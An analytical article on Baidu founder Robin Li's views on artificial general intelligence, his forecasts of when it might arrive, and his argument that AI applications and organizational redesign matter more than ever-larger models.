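# Robin Li's views on artificial general intelligence, its timing and its risks

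## Robin Li, Baidu and the 2017 book "Intelligent Revolution"

Robin Li (Li Yanhong, 李彦宏), born in 1968, is a Chinese software engineer and entrepreneur who co-founded the search company Baidu in 2000 and still runs it as chairman and chief executive. Baidu owns China's dominant search engine, designs AI chips, rents out cloud computing, operates driverless taxis and trains ERNIE, its family of large AI models. Li has spoken publicly about AI for over a decade. He is enthusiastic about what it can do for industry but unenthusiastic about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as a human across most mental tasks, which is the stated aim of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In 2024 he said AGI was more than ten years away. His shares carry a majority of Baidu's votes, so his opinion directly affects what one of China's large AI developers tries to build.

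### Some terms

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and then uses as the base for many different products. Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, is built on one. Existential risk here means the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. It is much narrower than "AI risk" in the everyday sense, which includes job losses, fraud and car crashes, and a person can worry about those while dismissing existential risk.

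Li has used "AGI" in two senses. Sometimes he means human-level AI, as defined above, and sometimes he means something more demanding. In a November 2025 interview, which Campbell published as *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society* (2026), he described "so-called AGI" as one model that fits every purpose and is "better than anyone at every aspect". Someone could consistently expect the first and doubt the second, so it matters which one he means in a given remark.

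Older Chinese writing on AI often calls AGI 强人工智能, "strong AI". The Chinese cloud provider ctyun uses both terms for an AI that can do all the work humans do, and contrasts it with "weak AI", which stays within its own field. Wang Weilian, then a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, used a stricter definition in *奇点理论* ("Singularity theory", 2015), where strong AI marks the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence, and the "technological singularity" is the future period in which that happens and upends society. The term "general AI" was also in use. In May 2017 a panel at a Beijing conference debated whether big data and deep learning could lead to it, according to 活动家's *2017GAITC唇枪舌战* (2017). A Chinese text from 2017 that mentions strong AI may therefore mean human-level machines or something beyond them, and readers can tell which only from the context.

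### Baidu's route into AI

Li became interested in AI as an undergraduate in Beijing. When he arrived in the United States for graduate school in 1991, a professor advised him against the field, saying he would never find a job in it. He left the University at Buffalo with a master's degree in 1994 and went to work on search. In 1996 he created RankDex, an algorithm that scored web pages by the links between them. Google's later patent on its own ranking method refers to that work. In January 2000 he started Baidu with Eric Xu.

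Li told Campbell that when he planned Baidu, he saw how important search would be to the Chinese internet but could not yet connect search engines with AI. Around 2010, Baidu began ranking search results with machine learning, in which a program works out its rules from data instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. The data included how many people clicked on a given link. Deep learning, a form of machine learning that passes information through many layers of simple computing units, followed in 2012. It recognized images far more accurately than earlier techniques, and Li says Baidu began investing seriously that year.

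Li gave that chronology from memory more than a decade later, but reporting from the period fits it. MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (August 2014) discussed whether Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the world's leading AI researchers, could help Baidu challenge Silicon Valley's biggest companies. In Fortune (2015), Ng called talk of superintelligence overblown.

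In November 2016, the year before the book came out, Li said that the age of the mobile internet was over and that the future belonged to AI. In February 2017, at a gathering of Chinese entrepreneurs in Yabuli, he called the change from 2016 to 2017 a watershed and said that internet companies, including Baidu, had to change how they thought. Huanqiu Tech's *李彦宏:中国互联网正经历“分水岭式”变革* (2017), which reported the remarks, described him as the first Chinese internet boss to invest across the whole of AI. Baidu had just recruited the senior executive Lu Qi, and Li Wenyao's *李彦宏调侃特朗普神助攻* (2017) reported that Li summed up the reason at the same forum as "artificial intelligence". Li also argued that changes to US immigration policy would help China attract researchers from all over the world, where until then it had mostly drawn people of Chinese descent.

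Baidu released ERNIE Bot in 2023. By late 2025 it had a fifth-generation model, and its Apollo Go robotaxis were running in about 22 cities. Li says tens of millions of developers use PaddlePaddle, Baidu's toolkit for building deep-learning systems. Throughout this period, he has argued that applications matter more than models.

### The book and its editions

*智能革命*, literally "intelligent revolution", came out in April 2017, a month after AI first appeared in the Chinese government's annual work report. Skyhorse published an English edition in September 2020 as *Artificial Intelligence Revolution: How AI Will Change Our Society, Economy, and Culture*.

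Cixin Liu (Liu Cixin in Chinese order), the science-fiction novelist who wrote *The Three-Body Problem*, contributed a preface to Robin Li's book but is not a co-author, although one retailer's listing for *Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2020) names him alongside Li on the author line. A library catalogue record lists only Li as author and credits Liu with a preface, and the title-page wording it transcribes supports this. Liu's opinions in the preface are therefore not evidence of Li's. The English edition also has a preface attributed to "Baidu Brain", the company's name for its AI technology.

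### What the book argues

According to the publisher's description of *智能革命* (2017), Li counts a technological change as a revolution if it keeps improving people's ability to perceive and understand, so that they can know, do and experience more. He holds that past revolutions did this and that AI does too, so it ranks with any of them.

The second part is about how AI differs from earlier revolutions, in which people had to adapt to machines. Li argues that in this one, machines take the initiative in learning about people and adapting to them, and then learn and innovate alongside them. Speech recognition gives this some support. A typist had to master the keyboard, whereas a speech-recognition system improves by training on recordings of how people already talk.

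The test judges a technology by what people gain from it, regardless of how intelligent the machine is. AI could pass by providing only better search, safer cars and cheaper loans, even if strong AI never arrives. However, the test counts only gains, so it provides no way to measure what people might lose.

The chapter list of Li's *Artificial Intelligence Revolution* has much the same emphasis. The first three chapters cover the history of AI in the internet age, its "historical mission" (to "Let Humans Know More, Do More, and Be More") and its success with big data and deep learning. Chapter 4 is about a "China Brain Project". Chapter 5 covers manufacturing, chapter 6 driverless vehicles and chapter 7 inclusive finance (financial services for people whom banks tend to neglect). Chapter 8 is "Every Enterprise Needs a Chief AI Officer". The singularity comes only in chapter 9, "Technical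 Singularity: The Self-Challenge of Artificial Intelligence". Chapter 10 is about meeting in "the Intelligent Age", and the last chapter is "Serious New Problems in the Brave New World".

Much of the book is about Baidu. Reviewing it for China Daily in *Shaping a smart world*, Xing (2017) found it "crammed with technological terms, company products" and the firm's own vision of AI, and thought it was meant to tell people interested in Baidu how the company would enter its next big market. Li had just staked his company on AI, so his view that it ranks with the great technological revolutions calls for some caution, although he may still be right.

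### Proposals to government

Li wrote for officials as well as customers. He was then a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the country's top advisory body, and the book overlaps with what he proposed at its annual session in March 2017. According to Xing, Li urges the government to carry out deeper and wider AI research at the national level and advocates using AI and big data against child trafficking and traffic congestion.

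The request for national research was well timed, since AI had just entered the work report, and it would also have suited Baidu, which stood to gain from public money and data in its field. The other two proposals address the kind of problem Li uses to explain what AI is good for. These problems are concrete, familiar to any Chinese reader, and solvable by narrow systems that do one job well.

Li later returned to the subject of traffic congestion, and was evidently willing to give dates for AI's effects on it. *Baidu's Robin Li on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang and Yu, 2023) records his forecast that smart systems would remove the need for China's restrictions on buying and driving cars by 2027, and that traffic jams would be basically gone by 2032.

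### Liu Cixin's preface

Liu's preface is darker than the publisher's account of the book. As Xing summarizes it, Liu sees two ways society might enter the age of AI. In one, people fail to adapt quickly enough to its widespread use, and social, economic and political troubles follow, with "waves of unemployment" and endless conflict. In the other, they manage the transition, and it becomes the biggest change ever in people's lives.

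This is in slight tension with Li's claim that machines now do the adapting, though the two can be reconciled. A machine may adapt to the person using it while the economy around that person still has to reorganize. A translator who enjoys using translation software, for example, can still lose work to it. But Li's contrast between old and new machines leaves open Liu's question of whether institutions can change fast enough.

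Liu has since moved towards expecting AI to take over a great deal. Asked in a March 2026 conversation whether AI might one day make humans obsolete, he said this trend was now visible. He suggested that people first hand over repetitive and less important tasks, then AI becomes involved in more important decisions, and eventually it may take over most of what humans do. Mi, Liu and colleagues published the conversation as *现实的引力与想象的边界* (2026). This too is Liu's opinion, and Li has not endorsed it.

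### Jobs, and Kai-Fu Lee's rival book

Kai-Fu Lee, another Chinese technology executive, published a book on the same subject within weeks of Li's. Lee had worked at Microsoft and Google before becoming an investor, and he wrote *Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2017, with Wang Yonggang, a former Google engineer. Lee was blunter than Li about disruption. Xing reports that in a speech at Columbia University that month, Lee said AI would turn every financial company upside down within ten years and replace traders, bankers and accountants. His book was nonetheless reassuring about employment as a whole, predicting that simple jobs would go, new ones would appear, and unemployment would be less serious than many feared.

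There is less evidence of Li's view on jobs. The English publisher says in its description that the book answers whether AI will replace human workers, and in which sectors, but does not give the answer. Xing writes that Li "paints a similar picture but with more details", directly after quoting Lee's reassurance about jobs. The most likely reading is that Li also expected new work to make up for the old, but this rests on a reviewer's paraphrase, which is weak evidence.

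The two men differed more clearly in what they did next, with Li asking the state to do more AI research while Lee warned about AI's effects on relations between states. *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点* (2017) reports that in a *New York Times* column that June, Lee named the unbalancing of the world economy and the shift in global power as the greatest threats from AI. Neither is an existential risk in the sense given above.

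### Strong AI and the singularity

Li devoted Chapter 9 to the singularity, a subject that anyone explaining AI to the Chinese public in 2017 could expect to be asked about. Two years earlier, a Chinese translation of a long American blog post on superintelligence had spread widely on WeChat. The post compared the birth of a superintelligent machine to the arrival of an all-powerful god on Earth. It alarmed enough readers that Wang Weilian wrote an article in reply, in which he asked in the subtitle whether singularity theory was science or junk.

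Neither the Chinese nor the English publisher's description attributes to Li a date for strong AI or a view on whether machines will surpass people. The chapter's subtitle, "The Self-Challenge of Artificial Intelligence", is consistent with either belief in strong AI or scepticism about it.

His colleagues' remarks only hint at what Li thought. Ng dismissed superintelligence in 2015. In March 2017, a few days before the book appeared, Zhang Yaqin, then Baidu's president, sat on a panel at the Boao Forum for Asia with Ben Goertzel, the researcher who did much to popularize the term AGI. The forum's summary, *人工智能* (2017), lists among the main points that AI replacing humans existed only in science-fiction films and could not yet happen in reality, but it does not attribute the point to anyone. At most, this indicates that a relaxed attitude to strong AI was respectable among the people Baidu's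 leaders associated with. Li's own view in 2017 could have been more or less relaxed.

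## When, and whether, Li expects AGI

Li gave his clearest forecast for AGI in May 2024, when he said it was more than ten years away. Eighteen months later he said he was "not even convinced" that AGI exists. This later remark does not replace or update the forecast, because he had a different idea of AGI in mind by then.

### A distant goal, 2018 to 2023

Sixteen months after his book came out, Li told an industry forum that "AI should not look like humans". Chen (2018) reported in *Baidu's Robin Li* that he saw little point in robots that walk, run and climb stairs, because machines had already taken over physical labour in the industrial age. He wanted machines that think like humans, which was also how he defined AGI. He called that goal "quite far away" because Baidu's researchers kept finding the work much harder than they had imagined, but he did not say how many years it would take.

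Taken literally, this definition is about how a machine thinks, whereas most definitions of AGI are about what a machine can do. A chess program can beat every grandmaster without thinking much like one, and an AI could in principle match people at most mental tasks in the same way. Li was probably speaking loosely, since his 2024 definition was about how smart the machine is, which is the ordinary sense of human-level AI.

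By May 2023 ChatGPT had made AGI a commercial subject, and Li was treating it as a field in which Baidu competed. In a speech to staff on 4 May, reported in Tencent's *李彦宏内部讲话:也许很快赶上ChatGPT 也许永远赶不上* (2023), he said computing power could not guarantee Baidu a lead in AGI technology, because a company can buy computing power but has to build its own ability to innovate. His example was the 2013 auction for the team of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, and two of Hinton's doctoral students. By his account, Baidu bid but lost to Google, which paid over $40 million more and still did not produce ChatGPT. One of the students, Ilya Sutskever, left Google to help found OpenAI. According to the headline, Li said Baidu might catch up with ChatGPT soon or might never do so. This frank uncertainty about his own company's progress is a little at odds with the firm forecast he made for the whole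 field a year later.

Later that month Li spoke at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing on how large models would change the world. He may have said there that such models show a path to AGI, but this is unconfirmed. Baidu Tech Salon's *How Large Models Are Redefining AI and Shaping the Next Industrial Revolution*, a secondhand summary of the speech, does not include the claim. If he did make it, he was less confident a year later. According to the summary, Li predicted that within ten years half of all jobs would involve prompt engineering, the skill of telling an AI model clearly what to do, and that this skill would matter more for pay than the ability to write code. The forecast assumes that a great many people will still be instructing AI in 2033, as one would expect from someone who thought AGI was a long way off.

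### "More than 10 years away"

At VivaTech, a large technology conference in Paris, Li said on 22 May 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away, which means no earlier than May 2034. He gave no latest date. According to Yicai Global, he thought that people who expected AGI in two to five years were overstating how soon it would arrive. Elon Musk had said that year that AGI would probably be available by 2026, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had placed it in the "reasonably close-ish future".

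NBC Bay Area quoted Li's reasoning. He defines AGI as a computer "as smart as a human", or sometimes smarter, and settles on "as smart" as what people would want. (The article's opening sentence describes the forecast as one about AI "smarter than humans", which is a higher bar than Li set.) He considers the best models of the day "far from that", and when he asks how anyone would reach that level of intelligence, he answers, "We don't know." For these two reasons, he expects AGI to take more than ten years.

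Li's claim that AGI was far off was reasonable at the time. Even ten months later, the best models could complete software tasks about an hour long only half the time.

The lack of a known route to AGI is weaker support for Li's ten-year minimum. If nobody knows how to build AGI, researchers might need decades to find the missing ideas, or they might find that existing methods are enough at a larger scale. That uncertainty is a reason to spread one's expectations over many years, including some before 2034. The lack of a route works better as a reply to Musk, who had named a year.

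Li thought AGI was possible, and he wanted it. At the same event he said that AI as good as humans could solve "the population problem". He reasoned that a country's output is each person's productivity multiplied by the number of people, so a country with AGI could have the productivity of eight billion people. He also wished AI were improving faster.

### "10 to 30 years"

Li's next big appearance was in October 2024, at a Harvard Business Review conference on the future of business, where he mentioned a period of 10 to 30 years. Some coverage seems to present this as a second timeline for AGI, but press reports differ on what he expected to happen in that period.

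Slashdot's *AI 'Bubble' Will Burst 99% of Players, Says Baidu CEO* (2024), which reproduces part of a report by The Register, reports Li's guess that AI will take another 10 to 30 years to displace human jobs. TechSpot instead reports that employment may shift over the next 10 to 30 years, which would allow the shift to begin immediately. Tech.co's *Baidu CEO Says AI Bubble Will Burst* applies the same range to AI becoming smarter than humans, with job losses as the consequence.

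Li's figure more likely referred to employment. Tech.co cites The Register for his remarks and adds that he was echoing what he had said in Paris, so its writer may well have merged the two appearances. But none of the three outlets quotes the sentence in which Li gave the figure, so the question can't be settled without his exact words. The nearest direct quotation, a call for companies, governments and ordinary people to prepare for "that kind of paradigm shift", fits either version. If Tech.co is right, Li once gave about 2054 as the latest date for AGI.

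The figure may already be out of date as a forecast about jobs. In November 2025 Li told Campbell that AI's effect on productivity would put "downward pressure" on employment in the near term, although he expected new technology to create many more jobs in the long run. Either the displacement he had in mind in 2024 was much larger, such as AI replacing people across most of the economy, or he changed his mind within thirteen months.

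Li's long timeline for AGI did not come from a low opinion of what AI could already do. At the Harvard event he said that hallucination was "pretty much" a solved problem and that users could basically trust a leading chatbot's answers, which was a generous assessment of the chatbots of 2024.

### "Not even convinced"

Li made the remark to Campbell about AGI in answer to a question about American policymakers who want a "Manhattan Project" for it. Li doubted AGI in his more demanding sense, a single model that outdoes everyone at everything. When Campbell asked whether he was putting AGI aside, Li replied that he did not think about it a lot and did not think "we should" build a super-smart AI that can be everything for everyone.

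This is a much higher standard than the one he used in Paris. No human is better than everyone else at everything, so an AI could be as smart as a human and still fall far short of that standard. Li therefore neither gives a new date in this remark nor withdraws the old one. His "should" also expresses a preference about what to build, not a judgment about whether anyone can build it.

One of Li's two arguments is that no company, including OpenAI, Google and Baidu, can build a foundation model that leads in every respect. He drew this from Baidu's practice. Baidu trained the fifth generation of ERNIE for the products it cares about most, such as search and "digital humans", the computer-generated presenters that sell goods in live video. Those presenters need persuasive scripts, so Baidu worked on creative writing and on following instructions, and Li said that ERNIE ranked first for creative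 writing. Other developers have other products and will put their effort elsewhere, so as long as effort is scarce, each will lead in some areas but not in all.

This is plausible as a prediction about competition between companies, and it fits Li's expectation that a few foundation models will survive. It is much weaker as an argument against AGI, because it compares models with each other, while AGI is about how models compare with people. The best chess programs take turns beating one another, but all of them beat every human. Similarly, foundation models could all outperform people at most mental work without any one model being the best overall. A developer could also combine several specialized models behind a single interface, which would look to the user very like the all-purpose system Li doubts.

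He also argued to Campbell that even someone as smart as Einstein will find it very hard to solve a problem without knowing it exists. He had in mind Chinese factories, where he thinks companies meet problems that Americans have never heard of.

In a speech at Baidu's Create conference for 2022, which Wang and Yu translated in abridged form, Li described a blind person trying to restore a scrambled Rubik's cube at one turn per second. By Li's figures, this takes 137 billion years without help, but two and a half minutes if somebody says after each turn whether the cube is closer to the solution or further from it. Since feedback makes all the difference here, Li concluded that innovation has to happen in the market, among users who respond to it, and that technology has "a compass" but no roadmap. Applied to AGI, his reasoning implies that a brilliant system with no access to the factory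 floor may do worse than a modest one that learns from it every day. Much of the knowledge used in a factory is not written down, and the owners may not want to share the rest.

That is a good reason to expect a gap between building a very capable AI and getting full value from it, but it does not count against the existence of AGI. Einstein had general intelligence even though he knew nothing about the problems of a Shenzhen assembly line. People can also remove the obstacle by telling the system about the problem, or by giving it access to the data and letting it look for problems itself. An AI that could learn a new trade as quickly as a bright recruit would meet Li's 2024 definition on this point, even if it started out knowing no more than the recruit.

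### The case for an earlier date

In the same interview, Campbell asked how AI would change society over ten years. Li said there was "huge uncertainty", and that a year earlier he could not have imagined AI looking as powerful as it did now. This is an awkward admission from someone who had forecast only eighteen months before that AGI was more than ten years away. AI had turned out stronger than he expected, and a forecaster who keeps underestimating progress has some reason to bring his dates forward, though Li did not say he had done so. TechNode's *Baidu Create 2026* (2026) reports that at the next Create conference, in May 2026, he called "self-evolution" a defining theme of the AI era and said that competition was moving from models to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little human direction. Neither remark implies a date for AGI, and agents are useful well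 short of it.

The strongest evidence for an earlier arrival is the growing length of the tasks AI can complete. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In March 2025 METR reported that the best models had a time horizon of about an hour on its mostly software-based tasks, and that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. At that pace it would pass 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in 2031.

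The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, went further in *AI 2027* (April 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. That would meet Li's 2024 standard for AGI more than six years earlier than he expected. It would also come close to the all-round superiority he told Campbell he did not believe in.

These forecasts deserve some caution. *AI 2027* describes one possible course of events, and the group acknowledged that progress could be slower. METR's numbers are firmer but narrower. Software suits AI unusually well because a program either passes its tests or fails them, which gives the AI clear feedback. Li's own theory of feedback implies that progress should be fast in software and slower in work where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is right.

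Li's forecast can't be confirmed until May 2034, though AGI could arrive and disprove it before then. Measurements like METR's can already test his reasons, and they suggest that the gap he described as "far from that" has been shrinking fast, at least in software. They are a weaker guide to the years just before 2034. Extended to that May, METR's trend reaches tasks of more than 25 working years, far longer than anything METR could test, and the trend may well break before then. Still, for Li to be right, progress would have to stall somewhere short of human level for more than seven years. There is little sign of a stall so far, so his minimum of ten years now looks too long.

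### An earlier forecast, on traffic

Li has made few dated predictions that anyone can check before 2034. The most specific is that limits on buying or driving cars will be unnecessary by 2027 and that there will be hardly any congestion by 2032. Xinmin Weekly quoted a January 2022 version, in which Li gave timelines of five and ten years and applied the prediction about limits to first-tier cities such as Beijing and Shanghai.

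The first deadline falls at the turn of 2026 and 2027, but the prediction is hard to judge because Li said that cities would not need the limits. A city could keep them out of habit or to reduce pollution, or drop them to help carmakers while its roads were still full. Li himself expected that ending the limits would boost car sales.

The forecast draws on figures from Baidu's traffic system, which links traffic lights across a city and uses software to time them together. In the centre of Baoding, a city in Hebei province, a congestion index fell by 6% over two years while the number of vehicles grew by 7% a year. In Huangpu, a district of Guangzhou, drivers used to meet three or four red lights and now met about one. Baidu concluded from a simulation that equipping every junction in a city would improve traffic flow by 15% to 30%.

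Those gains are useful, but they do not support Li's dates. If traffic grew at Baoding's 7% a year, it would use up a 15% gain in about two years and a 30% gain in under four. Traffic may well grow more slowly in the biggest cities, but that is partly because they limit car purchases, and lifting the limits would bring in buyers who have been waiting. Smarter lights might delay the return of congestion by a few years, but it is hard to see how they would end it.

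Baidu's plans for driverless taxis are easier to check. Xinmin Weekly reported that Apollo Go was due to reach 65 cities in 2025 and 100 in 2030. In November 2025 Li told Campbell that it was running in about 22, about a third of that year's target. He said the technology was ready but many cities did not yet allow driverless cars.

Li expected robotaxis to spread faster than they did, and was then surprised by how quickly AI models improved. Two cases are weak evidence of a pattern, but he seems to overestimate how fast institutions will accept AI and underestimate how fast its abilities grow. The second tendency is more relevant to his views on AGI timing, because in Paris he defined AGI by ability.

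## Why Li puts applications before AGI

Since early 2023 Li has told the AI industry to concentrate on applications, the products and services that use AI models. This advice does not depend on his doubt that AGI is a coherent goal. Someone who expected AGI by 2030 could still agree with him that companies train too many models and use them poorly.

### Too many models

At an industry event in Shenzhen in November 2023, Li said that "constantly redeveloping" large foundation models was "an enormous waste of social resources" and that the world needed millions of AI applications. *Building AI models is an ‘enormous waste of social resources’* (Confino, 2023) reports that he compared a large language model to an operating system. Developers need only a few of them, and the smartphone era's big new companies, such as Uber, came from the apps.

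Li may have been complaining about duplication, which would make his remark less hypocritical than it looks coming only a month after Baidu released ERNIE 4.0. Chinese companies were then training so many similar models that a Tencent executive spoke of a "war of a hundred models". If the country needed only a few, the rest were wasteful, and Li plainly thought that Baidu's should be among those few.

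Baidu had the same problem. In a conversation at the Baidu World conference in November 2026, Li said the company first let each business unit train its own models, which was inefficient, and later gave the work to a specialist team. 中华网's *李彦宏再谈AI转型的坑 组织效率与资源分散挑战* (2026) reports the exchange.

However, while a chief executive can see which of his own teams are duplicating work, nobody could have known in 2023 which of a hundred companies to close. DeepSeek, founded that year, was one of many Chinese companies training models, and in January 2025 its work forced much larger rivals to rethink their plans. Li himself said the next month that "innovation can't be planned" (Lim, 2025, *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up*). If so, some of the duplication was necessary to find out who was good at training models.

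### The value pyramid

By November 2025 Li was making the argument in economic terms. He told Campbell that the AI industry was a pyramid, with most of the value in chips, perhaps a tenth as much in models, and even less in applications. Deep News' *Robin Li* (2025) reports that in his Baidu World speech that month he put the value of applications at a tenth that of models. Li called this structure unhealthy and, according to Fan's *Baidu unveils new Kunlun chips* (2025), unsustainable. He wants the pyramid inverted, so that applications capture the most value.

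Li reasons that customers pay for applications, application developers pay for models, and model developers pay for chips, so in the long run customers' spending on applications has to cover the cost of the models and chips too. If it doesn't, investors are making up the difference, and at some point they will stop. Li told Campbell that without successful applications AI would be "just a bubble" and would burst sooner or later.

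This is right about the long run, but a bottom-heavy pyramid is weak evidence that anything is wrong today. Companies buy chips up front and use them for years, so a fast-growing industry will spend far more on equipment than it yet earns from customers. Li's ratios also depend on how one separates models from applications. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and sells ChatGPT to the public, so its revenue could count toward either layer.

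### The "Manhattan Project" and "AI Plus"

Li told Campbell that the mainstream American view is to treat AGI like the Manhattan Project and invest hugely to get there before China. He said China cares more about applications because it has many factories that need to make goods cheaply and efficiently. He had drawn a milder contrast in Paris in May 2024, saying that Americans and Europeans were focusing on the most advanced foundation model while people in China increasingly asked what the "killer app" would be (Fan, 2024, *Baidu CEO talks AI at 2024 VivaTech*).

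In the printed interview, Li says "the state" makes the American investment, but in the transcript of the accompanying video he says "they". "They" is more accurate, since private companies pay for most of the investment. The contrast is also too simple because the American companies that pursue AGI sell some of the world's most popular AI applications.

Li told Campbell that American investment in cutting-edge technology was "good, too", because it helps humanity explore what is possible, and that he follows it closely. He attributed China's different course largely to its circumstances. Chinese AI chips are two or three generations behind, and Chinese companies have less money, so they have concentrated on making models cheap to run. By his estimate, some cost a tenth or even a hundredth as much to run as their American counterparts. His argument is about what suits China, so it could be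 correct even if racing to AGI is the best strategy for the United States.

Putting applications first also fits "AI Plus", an initiative of the State Council, China's cabinet, to integrate AI across the economy and public services. In a commentary for the state-run *People's Daily*, Li called AI vital to "new quality productive forces", the government's term for growth driven by technology. Jiang reports in *Baidu founder Robin Li casts AI as the driver* that Li also promised to increase Baidu's investment in frontier infrastructure and models, so putting applications first has not meant giving up on models. The policy gives Li another reason to promote applications, but he did not get the idea from it. He was already telling people to focus on applications in 2023, before Beijing adopted the "AI Plus" slogan in 2024.

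### From models to agents

Li has used Baidu's Create conferences to win developers over. In Wuhan in April 2025 he told them that without applications even the most advanced models and chips are "essentially meaningless", according to TMTPost's *Without Applications, AI Models and Chips Like DeepSeek are Essentially Meaningless*. TechNode's *Baidu unveils big bets on AI apps and affordable models* (2025) reports that he also warned them that better models make new applications possible but can make existing ones redundant. A developer might spend a year building software to correct a model's translations, only for the next model to translate well without it. Li advised developers to find the right use, pick the right model and learn a little about fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the job the model will do.

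At the next Create, in May 2026, Li said that for the first time an application, not a model, had made AI go viral. TechNode's *Baidu Create 2026 CEO says AI is moving from model competition* (2026) reports that he meant agents and thought users would pay for AI that gets things done. Caixin's *Baidu CEO Says AI Agents Will Be the Measure of AI Success* (2026) adds that he again urged developers to turn from foundation models to practical applications.

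He also proposed measuring success by "daily active agents", the number of agents at work and delivering results on a given day. He preferred this to counting tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes and that sellers charge for, because tokens measure cost. He predicted that the worldwide number of daily active agents could one day pass 10 billion. But like a token count, this number can rise without anyone being better off, since a company could double its count by splitting each job between two agents.

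Baidu (2026) says in a press release that its Famou agent planned where ships berth, which equipment to use and which cargo to move first at a highly automated port, and improved performance there by 10.21%. The figure is the company's own, but this kind of evidence is more useful because a port can check such a gain against its records.

### The intelligent organization

At Baidu World on 12 November 2026, Li compared AI to electricity. He said AI had not yet brought the benefits people had expected because companies had behaved like a factory that installs a new electric motor and changes nothing else. He said the new factory would be the "intelligent organization", a company designed around AI that would replace today's hierarchies. 新华网's *李彦宏首提“组织进化三原则”，判断AI下一幕是智能组织* (2026) gives the fullest account of the speech.

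The history of electrification supports Li. At first, many manufacturers replaced a steam engine with one large motor that drove the same shafts and belts, and they gained little. The big gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work. The economic historian Paul David used this episode in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much.

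Li gave three principles for the redesign:

- **Organise work by task instead of by job.** Li expects jobs to converge on two broad types, "builders", who create new things, and "sellers", who win other people's trust. Baidu's cloud business used to pass a customer from a sales team to a delivery team to a product team. According to 紫牛新闻's *如何让AI推进智能组织建设？* (2026), it now also has engineers who do all three.
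- **Record tacit knowledge**, the know-how that employees carry in their heads. Once it is on a company platform, colleagues and agents can reuse it, and Li argues that competitors cannot copy it or poach it.
- **Design complete workflows that measure their own results.** The measurements give AI systems the feedback they need to keep improving, which is Li's older argument applied to a whole company.

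Li offered Baidu as an early test. Over a year, the number of agents active inside the company each day rose from about 5,000 to 37,000, and the tasks they completed each week rose from 84,000 to over a million. These numbers show that Baidu's staff use agents a lot, but not what the tasks were worth. A Baidu vice-president gave a more direct measure, saying that output per person in research and development is up 40%. But the company's head of human resources said at the same conference that most of the past year's benefits from AI had stayed at the individual level. By that account, even Baidu has only begun to get the organizational gains Li describes.

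The comparison with electricity also has a weakness. An electric motor did much the same job from one year to the next, so a manufacturer could redesign a factory around it once. AI models change every few months, so a company that reorganises around the agents of 2026 may have to do it again in 2027. However, an AI might help redesign a factory, which a motor could not do.

### "Most urgent"

Five days later, Li shared a panel at the APEC CEO Summit in Shenzhen with Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree. Wang called the moment in AI "most exciting" and Li called it "most urgent", according to Yicai Global's *Unitree, Baidu Founders Split AI Outlooks* (2026). Li said that most companies had yet to see meaningful gains in revenue or profit from AI. AsiaOne's *Baidu CEO says AI investment must deliver profits to avoid bubble* (2026) reports his warning that the fear of a bubble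 "could well become a reality" if that did not change.

财新网's *李彦宏：企业要为AI重塑组织架构 百度内部也做了“激进”尝试* (2026) reports that Li saw intense activity in the lower layers, but that applications were spreading more slowly than he had expected. New models were arriving quickly and cloud rents were rising. Token use was also growing fast, partly because many companies had bought allowances for their staff. Token use can therefore rise well before employers know whether they are getting anything for the money.

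His 2026 warning was more serious than the one he gave in October 2024, when he predicted that a bubble would burst for 99% of AI players, because he was now worried about the customers. Many AI companies could fail even if AI were very useful to everyone else.

He had sounded more relaxed at Baidu World, where he and Yang Yuanqing, the head of Lenovo, agreed that it was too early to discuss the return on AI spending. The two positions are compatible if Li wants each company to experiment freely but worries about what happens if most of the experiments have failed after a few years. But he did not say how long companies should wait for a return, which makes it hard to tell whether continued spending is reasonable patience or part of a bubble.

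Profits are also an imperfect test. If every company in an industry adopts AI, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers. Their profits would then stay flat even though AI had made them much more productive, and they would keep paying for it because they could not compete without it. So flat profits would be a worrying sign, but not proof of a bubble.

### Does organisation set the pace?

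Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, researchers who don't sell AI agents, give Li's argument its best outside support in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended work. Li's third principle is in effect an attempt to make more of a company's work checkable.

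If they are right, a better model will do little for a company that can't use the one it has, and reorganising will often help more. However, they do not conclude that anyone should stop improving models, and they take seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research.

That prospect matters because slow organizations are a bottleneck only while AI has to work through them. A sufficiently capable AI could learn undocumented know-how on its own, and new companies could use AI from the start and take customers from older ones that were slow to change. Both would probably weaken Li's argument as models improve, although changing laws and physical equipment and earning customers' trust would still take time.

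### What AGI laboratories have already produced

The best evidence against Li's priorities comes from software, where companies that openly pursue very advanced general AI have produced much practical value. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). Claude is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic got this extremely useful application by improving its general abilities.

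Lines of code are a poor measure of value, so engineers are certainly not 45 times as productive. The number also isn't directly comparable with Baidu's 40%, which measures something else. Still, it is hard to believe that Anthropic could have achieved such a change by reorganising around the models of 2023. Li accepts much of this. At Create 2026 he said that the key breakthroughs of the past few years had come largely from better foundation models, and his warning about redundant applications implies that a better model can be worth more than the software built on a worse one.

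Anthropic's experience also partly supports Li. Its engineers now spend more time directing and reviewing and less time writing code line by line, which is the kind of reorganization he recommends. Baidu says its general-purpose agent, DuMate, generates 90% of the DuMate team's code, so a company that puts applications first can reach a similar share.

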